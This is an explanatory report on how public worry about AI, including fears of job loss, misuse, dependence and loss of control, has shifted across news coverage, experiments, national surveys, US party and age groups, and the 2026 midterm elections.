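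Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported some harm from AI. Economic risks, including job loss, appeared in 25.3% of them, and deception and manipulation in 18.5%. Another 14.2% covered what the team calls cognitive risks, which include over-reliance, damage to mental health and the loss of human creativity or contact. Only 7.2% covered existential risks, including loss of control. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o categorized the articles, and its categories often differed from those chosen by human readers. The team kept only the six broad groups in which GPT-4o identified at least 70% of the cases that people had found.

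The second study is smaller, but its classification of articles was more reliable. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined 12,385 articles from six countries. Over-reliance and loss of human agency were the least covered category, at 9.3%. In the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm and 31.1% covered misuse. Another 20.0% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That category doesn't measure fear of losing control because it also includes chatbot errors.

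Even within a category, outlets may describe different dangers. Allaham and colleagues found that misuse made up a larger share of coverage in right-leaning American outlets (43.1%) than in left-leaning ones (36.2%). But the concern in some of the right-leaning articles was that governments would make AI "woke", while in left-leaning ones it was that AI would spread far-right content. On safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and left-leaning ones about weak guardrails.

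Both studies pool almost three years of news, so they show how much coverage each danger received but not when it grew. Databases of reported incidents are the best sources for more recent changes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one based on news reports from around the world. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, some of which took a growing share of coverage while others declined or came and went. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news.

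The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported harms, shows that deepfake scams were still prominent in reporting early in the year. It also contains a cluster of incidents involving AI agents from several months before the agent stories of September. But its counts are a poor measure of trends. Atherton (2026) explains that the 148 incidents added between May and July included old cases, and that the editors' own searches can produce clusters, such as a batch of reports from Kosovo.

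### Does public worry match the news?

If news coverage set the public's priorities, the dangers people name should roughly match the ones they read about most. The table compares the 27-country study with the main reasons Americans gave Pew in June 2025 for rating AI's risks high.

| Danger | Share of articles on AI's harms, 2022–2024 | Share of Americans' reasons, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 25.3% | 9% |
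| Misuse | 18.5% (deception and manipulation) | 11% |
| Dependence and other effects on users | 14.2% | 27% |
| Loss of control or extinction | 7.2% | 9% to 17% |

The dangers rank very differently in the news and among people's reasons. Jobs and the economy come first in the news but last, or joint last, among the reasons, while dependence rises from third in the news to first. The lower figure for loss of control counts only people who mentioned AI taking over, and the higher one adds those who said that nobody controls AI.

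The comparison is imperfect because the articles come from many countries and stop eight months before the survey, and because Pew's earlier questions may have prompted people to think of dependence. The mix of countries is probably not the main reason for the mismatch, since social and economic harm was also the largest category in the six-country study's American articles. Coverage of dependence may also have grown after October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI.

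People may not need news coverage to worry about dependence, since a parent can see a child using a chatbot to do her homework. Allaham and colleagues point out that the media influence opinion more when people have little personal experience of a technology. By that reasoning, news should have the most effect on fear of extinction, because nobody has experienced it.

Testing this would require a monthly count of articles about extinction to compare with YouGov's polls, and none of these studies provides one. The political differences don't fit a simple version of the theory. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. But in YouGov's polls, liberals became more worried about extinction between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives did not. Left-leaning outlets may have caught up since 2024.

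The timing of the 2023 jump in concern fits agenda-setting better. In the ten newspapers Sanguinetti and Palomo studied, the number of AI headlines rose every month, from 44 in November 2022 to 446 the following May, so coverage was already growing before Pew's measure of concern jumped. But chatbot use was growing too, and new models gave both journalists and the public something to react to.

Comparing people who follow AI news with people who don't wouldn't show whether coverage changes their fears, because people who are already worried may seek out more news. Coverage might also have mixed effects. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in which reading about AI could produce trust and fear at the same time.

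### Does one fear displace another?

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. A week later *The Washington Post* published an article that was similarly dismissive of extinction fears, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Such critics worry that talk of extinction draws limited attention away from bias, fraud and lost jobs.

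In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and nobody took part twice.

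Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the style was the same for every topic. Participants then rated outcomes of each kind on whether AI would cause them or be capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

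The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
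| Existential risks: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate harms: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
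| Immediate harms: likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms: impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms: impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem only slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The change was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range.

Only one of the seven results for immediate harms suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from them. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual threshold for significance. The larger June experiment didn't replicate this. Its estimate was +0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

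In every group of the June experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of both kinds of harm about equally. These ratings may not hold for the whole country, because the AIMS survey's team found that Prolific's volunteers see less risk in AI than the survey's usual sample does. The comparison between groups is much more reliable than the ratings themselves, because people were assigned to groups at random.

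The title's claim that existential narratives "do not distract" is still broader than what the experiments tested. People can rate every danger as serious, as they can on YouGov's list, but they have to divide their attention. In the first two experiments, people also ranked the dangers, which comes closer to testing the critics' claim, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. A survey of the public also cannot show whether talk of extinction draws journalists, politicians or research money away from other problems. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

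The experiments also leave out dependence on AI. The immediate harms they covered were mainly bias, misinformation and job loss, so they don't show whether stories about scams make people worry less about their children's thinking skills, or the reverse.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes further and argues that fears of AI tend to reinforce one another. In February, headlines about extinction also raised the ratings for immediate harms, which supports this claim, but the smaller increases in June could be chance. Most worries rose together in YouGov's polls, which also fits the claim, but a general change of mood would explain that just as well.

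Campaigners want to find the message that moves people most. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have failed to keep the public engaged. Even if they are right, the two kinds of message need not compete, because a weak message about extinction can leave other fears unchanged, which is roughly what Hoes and Gilardi found.

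### A public talk at Harvard

An hour of argument might change people's fears more than five headlines would. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

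For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at the start and end of an evening event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded.

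The mean answer rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the change because the ranges are so wide. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same answer.

People who were new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just spent an hour with a specialist might rate their own knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

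The audience differed greatly from the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was also no control group. This matters less than usual for such a short event, since little else could have changed people's minds between the two surveys. But without a comparison audience, such as one at a talk on AI in medicine, the surveys can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of sitting among worried people and answering the same question twice. Forty people completed only the first survey, so any who left unconvinced would be missing from the results.

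Kestin and Soares asked about no other danger, so their survey says nothing about displacement.

### From a few headlines to years of news

Both studies measured opinions soon after people read or heard the message. The effect could have faded by the following week, as often happens with persuasive messages. It could also build up if similar stories keep appearing, in which case the response to five headlines would be a poor estimate of the response to three years of coverage.

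Another reason the experiments may understate the effect of news is that by February 2024 the control group had already lived through more than a year of heavy coverage, including the 2023 warnings about extinction. The experiments therefore measure the effect of slightly more news, not the effect of news compared with none. The larger shifts among newcomers at Harvard are consistent with first exposure mattering most, but 15 people are too few to establish this.

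However, the experiments showed headlines to people who might otherwise never have looked at them. Outside an experiment, people who find AI boring scroll past, and those who read on may then see a reply dismissing the danger. News can also spread a fear through conversations with friends and colleagues to people who never saw the story. An experiment could capture more of this by changing people's news feeds for several months, then interviewing them again some time after the change ends.

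## Do other countries show the same shifts?

ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of 2023 made news far beyond the United States. If they caused the American jump in concern, people in similar countries should have become more worried at about the same time. Worry did rise in Britain, though apparently by less. It rose again in Britain and Australia between 2024 and 2026, much as it did in Gallup's American polls. It is much less clear which fears grew, because no survey outside the US seems to have tracked loss of control, misuse and dependence separately for years.

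### Britain before and after ChatGPT

The British government surveyed attitudes to data and AI four times between late 2021 and summer 2024, each time questioning more than 4,000 adults online. The second round makes a good baseline because its interviews took place in June and July 2022, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published the results in *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022) four weeks before ChatGPT's launch. The third round ran from 11 to 23 August 2023, days after the Pew survey that found the jump in American worry.

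In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey, respondents rated the impact they expected AI to have on society, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The share choosing 0 to 3 rose from 20% to 25% in the third round. For random samples of this size, the margin of error on the change would be just under 2 percentage points. Although the respondents were volunteers chosen to match the population on age, sex, region and a few other traits, rather than a random sample, the rise is probably real.

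Pew's rise was 14 points, nearly three times the British one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the surveys measure concern differently. Someone with mild misgivings and no enthusiasm counts as "more concerned than excited" in Pew's survey, but might well give AI a 4 or 5 on the British scale.

The government also asked people for one word to describe how they felt about AI. "Scary" was the most common answer each time, making up about 9% of valid answers in 2022, 12% in 2023 and 14% in 2024 (calculated from the published counts). Most of the increase came in the year of ChatGPT's launch. Over the same two years, "robot" fell from 7% to 3%. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), suggests that people were moving from sensational ideas of AI to more realistic ones, though the rise in "scary" implies that the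 realistic ones frightened them at least as much.

People who hardly use the internet also became more pessimistic. The government interviewed about 200 of them by telephone in each round, and among those who had heard of AI, the share expecting a negative impact rose from 3% to 38%. That change is suspiciously large for such small samples, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But few of these people can have been reacting to their own use of a chatbot, which fits the American evidence that concern rose among people who paid little attention to AI.

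The 2024 round can't be used to extend the trend because DSIT evidently redrew the boundaries between the negative, neutral and positive groups. DSIT reports that 33% expected a negative impact and 43% a positive one, up from 25% and 14% a year earlier. The neutral share fell from 58% to about 20%.

The polling firm Ipsos found a similar break in its yearly survey of dozens of countries. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a "sudden movement" in attitudes between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which it attributes to ChatGPT, and little movement since. That supports a cause shared across countries, but yearly surveys can't show whether the cause was ChatGPT or the warnings.

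### A second rise

Ipsos's description of little movement since 2023 doesn't fit Britain or Australia. The best British series comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which draws its sample at random from people who answered its earlier surveys. ONS (2026) reports the June 2026 results, from 3,510 people. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults that month for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Ipsos's *The British reserve* (2026) adds a question about products and services that use AI. For Australia, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a poll by the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank.

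| Country | Survey | Answer | Earlier results | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | ONS | AI has more risks than benefits | 26% (November 2023), 25% (August 2024) | 38% |
| Britain | ONS | Disagree that AI will benefit me | 14% (November 2023), 20% (August 2025) | 27% |
| Britain | King's College London | AI has more risks than benefits | 48% (October 2023) | 52% |
| Britain | Ipsos | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46% (2023) | 38% |
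| Australia | Lowy Institute | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 52% (2024) | 64% |

All five series moved in the pessimistic direction. The King's change is the weakest evidence, because four points is only slightly more than chance could produce with samples of about 2,000. Pessimism in the King's poll was also 14 points above the ONS figure for the same month, probably because 43% of ONS respondents chose "equal benefits and risks", while 86% of people in the King's poll chose one of the two opposing answers. When fewer people choose a middle answer, more will give a pessimistic one, and the poll will show less change if most of the movement is into and out of the middle.

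The ONS reworded its definition of AI between 2024 and 2026 to say that AI can work "independently" of humans. The new wording might have unsettled a few respondents, but it can't explain the seven-point rise since August 2025 in the share of people who disagree that AI will benefit them, because the definition stayed the same over those months.

Pessimism grew at a similar time in Gallup's American poll, between 2025 and 2026. In Britain, about half the rise in people expecting no benefit came after August 2025, and Ipsos found that excitement about AI products fell eight points in a year, to 29%. The American rise is therefore unlikely to be due only to something specific to the US, such as its party politics. However, the ONS series starts in November 2023, too late to show whether British worry spiked that spring and then eased, as American worry may have done in Gallup's poll.

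### Which dangers worry people in Britain?

Two government surveys let respondents choose among all three fears. In August 2023, respondents to the tracker could pick up to three listed dangers that they thought "represent the greatest risks from the use of AI in society". In a new survey run from November 2025 to March 2026, respondents could pick as many answers as they liked to the question, "Which of the following, if any, concerns you about the use of AI?" DSIT (2026) reports the new survey's results from 30,698 adults at randomly chosen addresses.

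| Danger | August 2023: up to three greatest risks | 2025–26: any concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control | 34% | Not among the six figures reported |
| Misuse | 23% (cybercrime and terrorism) | 62% (deepfakes) |
| Dependence | 35% (creativity and problem-solving) | 57% (creative or critical thinking) |
| Job loss | 45% | 63% |

DSIT shows that the later questionnaire did offer the option "AI evolving to the point that it cannot be controlled". The option isn't among the most common concerns the department lists, which go down to 57%, so presumably fewer people than that chose it.

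The two questions had different formats, and question format also changes the ranking of fears in American polls. In addition, deepfakes are a more familiar kind of misuse than terrorism. The results therefore don't show that Britons stopped fearing loss of control and started fearing misuse. The department plans to run the new survey every year, which should eventually produce a trend.

Inaccurate information topped the later list at 74%, followed by privacy at 69%. Both options leave open who is to blame. ONS found something similar when it asked how AI could harm people's own lives. Difficulty telling whether news is fake came first (81%), then use of personal data without consent (77%) and cybercrime (63%).

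Other British surveys measure the general mood. Opinium carried out King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) in April 2026, as the first round of a planned series. It found that 41% of respondents agreed with "I am afraid of AI" and 48% said they would rather avoid it. Roughly four in ten expected AI to leave young people worse off than their parents' generation at developing useful skills, about twice the share who expected it to leave them better off. *UK Compass*, for which YouGov interviewed people in December 2025, found that 69% were concerned about AI's future and 19% were excited.

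The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, have surveyed the public about AI twice. According to the National Centre for Social Research's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*, the second survey, which builds on one from 2022, asked about the benefits and risks of particular uses, such as driverless cars and facial recognition in policing. Asking about particular uses makes the answers more concrete but doesn't show why people are worried, since unease about police facial recognition could be a fear of either misuse or dependence.

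The closest thing to a repeated ranking outside the US comes from the Safe AI Campaign, an Australian campaign for AI regulation. Its *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that jobs, privacy and criminal misuse were the top concerns in February 2026, as they had been six months earlier. The mix of worries held steady over this short period, even though Australians had become much more negative overall since 2024.

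### Where concern is lower

Americans were among the people most worried about AI in a 2025 survey of 25 countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea.

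Part of the gap may come from how people took the survey. Pew interviewed most people outside the US by telephone or face to face, while Americans mostly answered online, and people can be more reluctant to sound negative when talking to an interviewer. But this effect is hardly enough to explain a difference of more than 30 points between the US and South Korea.

The Ipsos survey, which asks about excitement and nervousness separately, also finds South Koreans enthusiastic. Ipsos (2026) reports these figures for products and services that use AI:

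| Country | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% |
| Australia | 36% | 67% |

In China, 83% of respondents were excited, as were 74% in South Korea. In India, 79% were excited and 63% were nervous, so at least 42% must have been both. Indians are nearly as nervous as Australians and differ from them mostly in being more excited, which Pew's comparison of the two feelings doesn't show.

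Public opinion in China was very different over the same years. In the Ipsos survey of late 2021, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and in 2024 the figure was 83%. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so this is a poor test of ChatGPT's effect on opinion. But Chinese companies soon released rivals, and respondents were no less likely to see AI as beneficial on balance afterwards. The question doesn't measure whether worry grew among people who still saw more benefits than drawbacks.

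Neither Pew's question nor the Ipsos questions separate fears of loss of control, misuse and dependence. Asking about "products and services" probably also makes people think of things they might buy rather than extinction.

### What might explain the differences?

Trust in regulators may help explain why countries differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and trust their own governments most to regulate it. Pew Research Center found that, within countries, people who are keener on AI generally trust their country more to regulate it.

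Americans are twice as likely as Greeks to trust their country to regulate AI effectively (44% compared with 22%), yet about half of each are mostly concerned about AI. Trust may also follow from enthusiasm about AI, or both may come from contentment with whoever is in power, since Pew found that views on regulation often track support for the governing parties. A strict law doesn't seem to be enough to reassure people either. The EU's AI Act covers Italy and Greece, which are among the most worried countries, though most of the Act had not yet taken effect when Pew did its interviews.

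Economic expectations could explain the timing of the second British rise, but they explain the pattern across age groups less well. In the ONS surveys, the share naming employment as an important issue facing the country went from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, while the share seeing more risks than benefits in AI rose by 13 points. Almost half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of those aged 70 and over, yet ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who saw more risks than benefits. Retired people can't hold that view mainly because they fear for their own jobs. Among younger people, that fear may be offset by the benefits they expect, since they were also much more likely to say AI would help them.

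Expectations about jobs don't explain why Americans are unusually worried, at least compared with Britons. King's College London found that 28% of people in the UK expected AI to create enough new jobs to replace those lost, while 35% of Americans expected this in a January 2026 Ipsos poll.

Exposure to AI has no consistent effect on how people feel about it. Pew Research Center found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI, and that older adults are more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries. This pattern doesn't hold between countries. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the US had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, but Americans are among the most worried. In Britain, the June 2026 poll for King's College London found that Generation Z used AI more regularly than millennials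 or baby boomers, but still thought it had more risks than benefits and was more likely to limit its use.

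## Who is worried, and does worry affect votes?

Since 2021, concern about AI in the United States has grown fastest among Democrats and young adults, but few Americans call AI one of the country's main problems. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters responded more clearly to data centres than to any other part of AI, largely because of how they might affect electricity bills.

### Party and ideology

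In 2021 Pew found Republicans more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were level. National concern rose over those years, so it must have risen more among Democrats.

Liberals have become more concerned than conservatives about AI causing human extinction. In 2023, YouGov found that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 44% and 61%. The 19-point rise among liberals is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each poll had only about 1,000 respondents, a quarter of them liberal, the margin of error on that change would be about 9 points.

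Several broader questions also divide the parties. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on confidence in AI to act in the public interest, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked workers about their jobs. Early in the summer, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI. In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked a random sample of 2,140 adults a similar question (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The "very serious" figures come from YouGov's September poll with *The Economist*.

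| Date | Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Rutgers | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 56% | 45% |
| August 2026 | Rutgers | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 44% | 56% |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg | Worried about losing job or hours to AI (workers only) | 50% | 32% |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
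| September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The parties swapped places between the two Rutgers polls, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in that time, so some respondents may have been judging the people in charge of AI policy more than the technology. Pew's results fit this explanation, since Republicans were the more concerned party under Biden and the gap had closed by Trump's first year back in office. If the explanation is right, the gap could reverse again under a Democratic president.

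The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is moving too fast was 5 points in early summer and 22 in September, mostly because fewer Republicans thought it was. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that between the two polls, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump argued against one, saying China would gain. Some Republicans may have followed his lead. The polls used different methods, but that would more likely have shifted both parties' answers in the same direction. The parties were already divided in December 2025, when Fox News found that Democrats and liberals were more likely than Republicans and conservatives to favour a slower pace.

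It isn't known whether fears of misuse and dependence are also dividing by party, because no pollster seems to have published results by party for the same question on either fear at two dates. Worry about job loss differed by 18 points between the parties among workers in the Annenberg survey, but this is a single reading, so the gap could be old. The party split over whether AI's risks are "very serious" suggests that the divide extends beyond extinction, but doesn't show which other dangers it covers. Yet Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to give high priority to human control of AI and to protecting workers.

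Neither party has gained much trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Fox News (2026) had found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46% among registered voters in April, also within the margin of error. That left only 3% for any other answer, so most people who trusted neither party must have picked one anyway.

### Age

Pew's national figure has hardly changed since 2023, but that stability conceals large movements in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

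| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in all four age groups after ChatGPT's launch, but the groups then diverged. Among under-30s, concern rose 16 points between 2024 and 2026, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen 12 points since 2023. Excitement rose by only one point, so most of the shift must have been to "equally concerned and excited".

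Many young adults must have changed their minds between 2021 and 2026. The under-30 group also changed as some people aged out and others turned 18, but fewer than four in ten of the 2026 group can be newcomers. If everyone else had stayed at 31% mostly concerned, more than nine in ten newcomers would have to be mostly concerned to bring the group to 55%.

Pew's question doesn't show what alarmed under-30s. Dependence may be one reason, since in 2025 they were much more likely than older people to expect AI to damage creative thinking and relationships. But they were still less concerned about AI overall that year than people aged 65 and over, so older people's concern must have rested more on other things. Work may be another reason, because people starting their careers have the most years of employment to lose.

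The change may have continued after Pew's June survey. In early summer, YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. Fortune reports that by late September, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over. The age bands differ, so the two results are only weak evidence of a continuing change.

### Few people put AI first

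In The Argument's poll of registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction.

The same subtraction shows that only about a third of the voters who ranked AI highly thought extinction likely, not much more than among voters in general. Rounding makes that estimate very rough, but it suggests that many of the people who care most about AI as a political issue do so for reasons other than extinction.

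Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical until people feel its effects, and compares it with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States. Overturning *Roe* was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Answers about extinction also change a lot with the wording of the question, so many of the 27% may hold the belief too weakly to rank AI above food prices.

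In later polls, AI's salience was as low or lower. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, and *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) reports an NBC News poll. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a survey of 1,952 registered voters that TrueDot.ai conducted and OpenAI paid for. The last figure in the table comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder discussed the figure at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

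| Date in 2026 | Poll | What people chose or named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | Gallup | Computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 1% at most |
| May–June | The Argument | AI among their top two issues | 6% |
| October | New York Times/Siena | AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote | Under 0.5% |
| October | NBC News | AI data centres as the country's most important issue | 3% |
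| Late October | TrueDot.ai | Data centres as the most important issue for their vote | 3% |
| November | Cygnal | AI as what drove their vote | 1% |

The lowest figures come from Gallup and the Times, which let people answer in their own words. The October polls were taken after the September resignation, the extinction warnings and the news about rogue agents, but they show no sign that those events made AI a higher priority for voters. None of the six polls distinguishes between fears of loss of control, misuse and dependence, so nobody can say which of the three matters most to voters.

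### Jobs and electricity bills

Job loss and electricity costs connect AI to household finances, which voters rank highly. About 70% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to both Pew's surveys and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). That share has grown by seven points since 2024 in Pew's surveys and by 14 points in less than a year in Quinnipiac's. The share expecting more jobs fell from 13% to 7% in Quinnipiac's polls.

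Some of that increase probably reflects a more negative view of AI in general. Between the same two Quinnipiac polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points for daily life and 10 points for education, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose 14 points.

Workers are less worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, 24% of workers were very or somewhat concerned in May 2023 that AI would make their job obsolete, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. YouGov's figures on extinction and other dangers similarly fell and then rose. Even in 2026, 69% of workers were not so concerned or not concerned at all about their jobs.

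Many people expect AI to cause job losses, but job loss isn't clearly a stronger fear than misuse or dependence. In April 2026, fewer people told YouGov they were very concerned about it than about deepfakes or declining creativity.

Data centres made electricity bills a political issue. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Annenberg found 49% opposed in the same period, but its survey let people say they were neutral, and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed. By the summer, opposition in Annenberg's surveys had grown by 12 points.

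TrueDot.ai asked voters what worried them about data centres. Higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. Even if harms from AI covered loss of control, misuse and dependence together, fewer voters chose it than higher bills. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bills.

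Opposition to data centres also rises the closer they are to home. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Fear of what AI might do to humanity would not explain this difference, because it would not depend on where the data centres were.

### What candidates campaigned on

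Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterms on 3 November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Of these themes, children's use of chatbots is the closest to fear of dependence. WilmerHale doesn't list loss of control of AI as a theme.

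Data centres gave candidates a local issue to campaign on. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio", and won by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centres and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia took similarly hard positions in their platforms. Nationwide, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

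Before polling day, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that political attacks on data centres were doing poorly with voters and that some candidates had begun to talk about other things, according to *Reason*.

Voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centres. Lundry counted 47, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Other counts put the number at 41, with one or two defeats. Support was weaker, averaging 51%, for procedural measures that didn't mention data centres, such as those requiring a public vote on any large development.

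These votes are strong evidence that people will act on their opposition to data centres when they have a direct way to do so. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because only about 260,000 people voted on the measures, many of them in places where people were already fighting over a particular project.

### How the campaign groups fared

Much of the AI money in the election went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, took money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and wanted one federal law to replace state rules. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, which wants binding safety rules for the most advanced AI. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails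 Alliance, attacked candidates they saw as too close to the industry.

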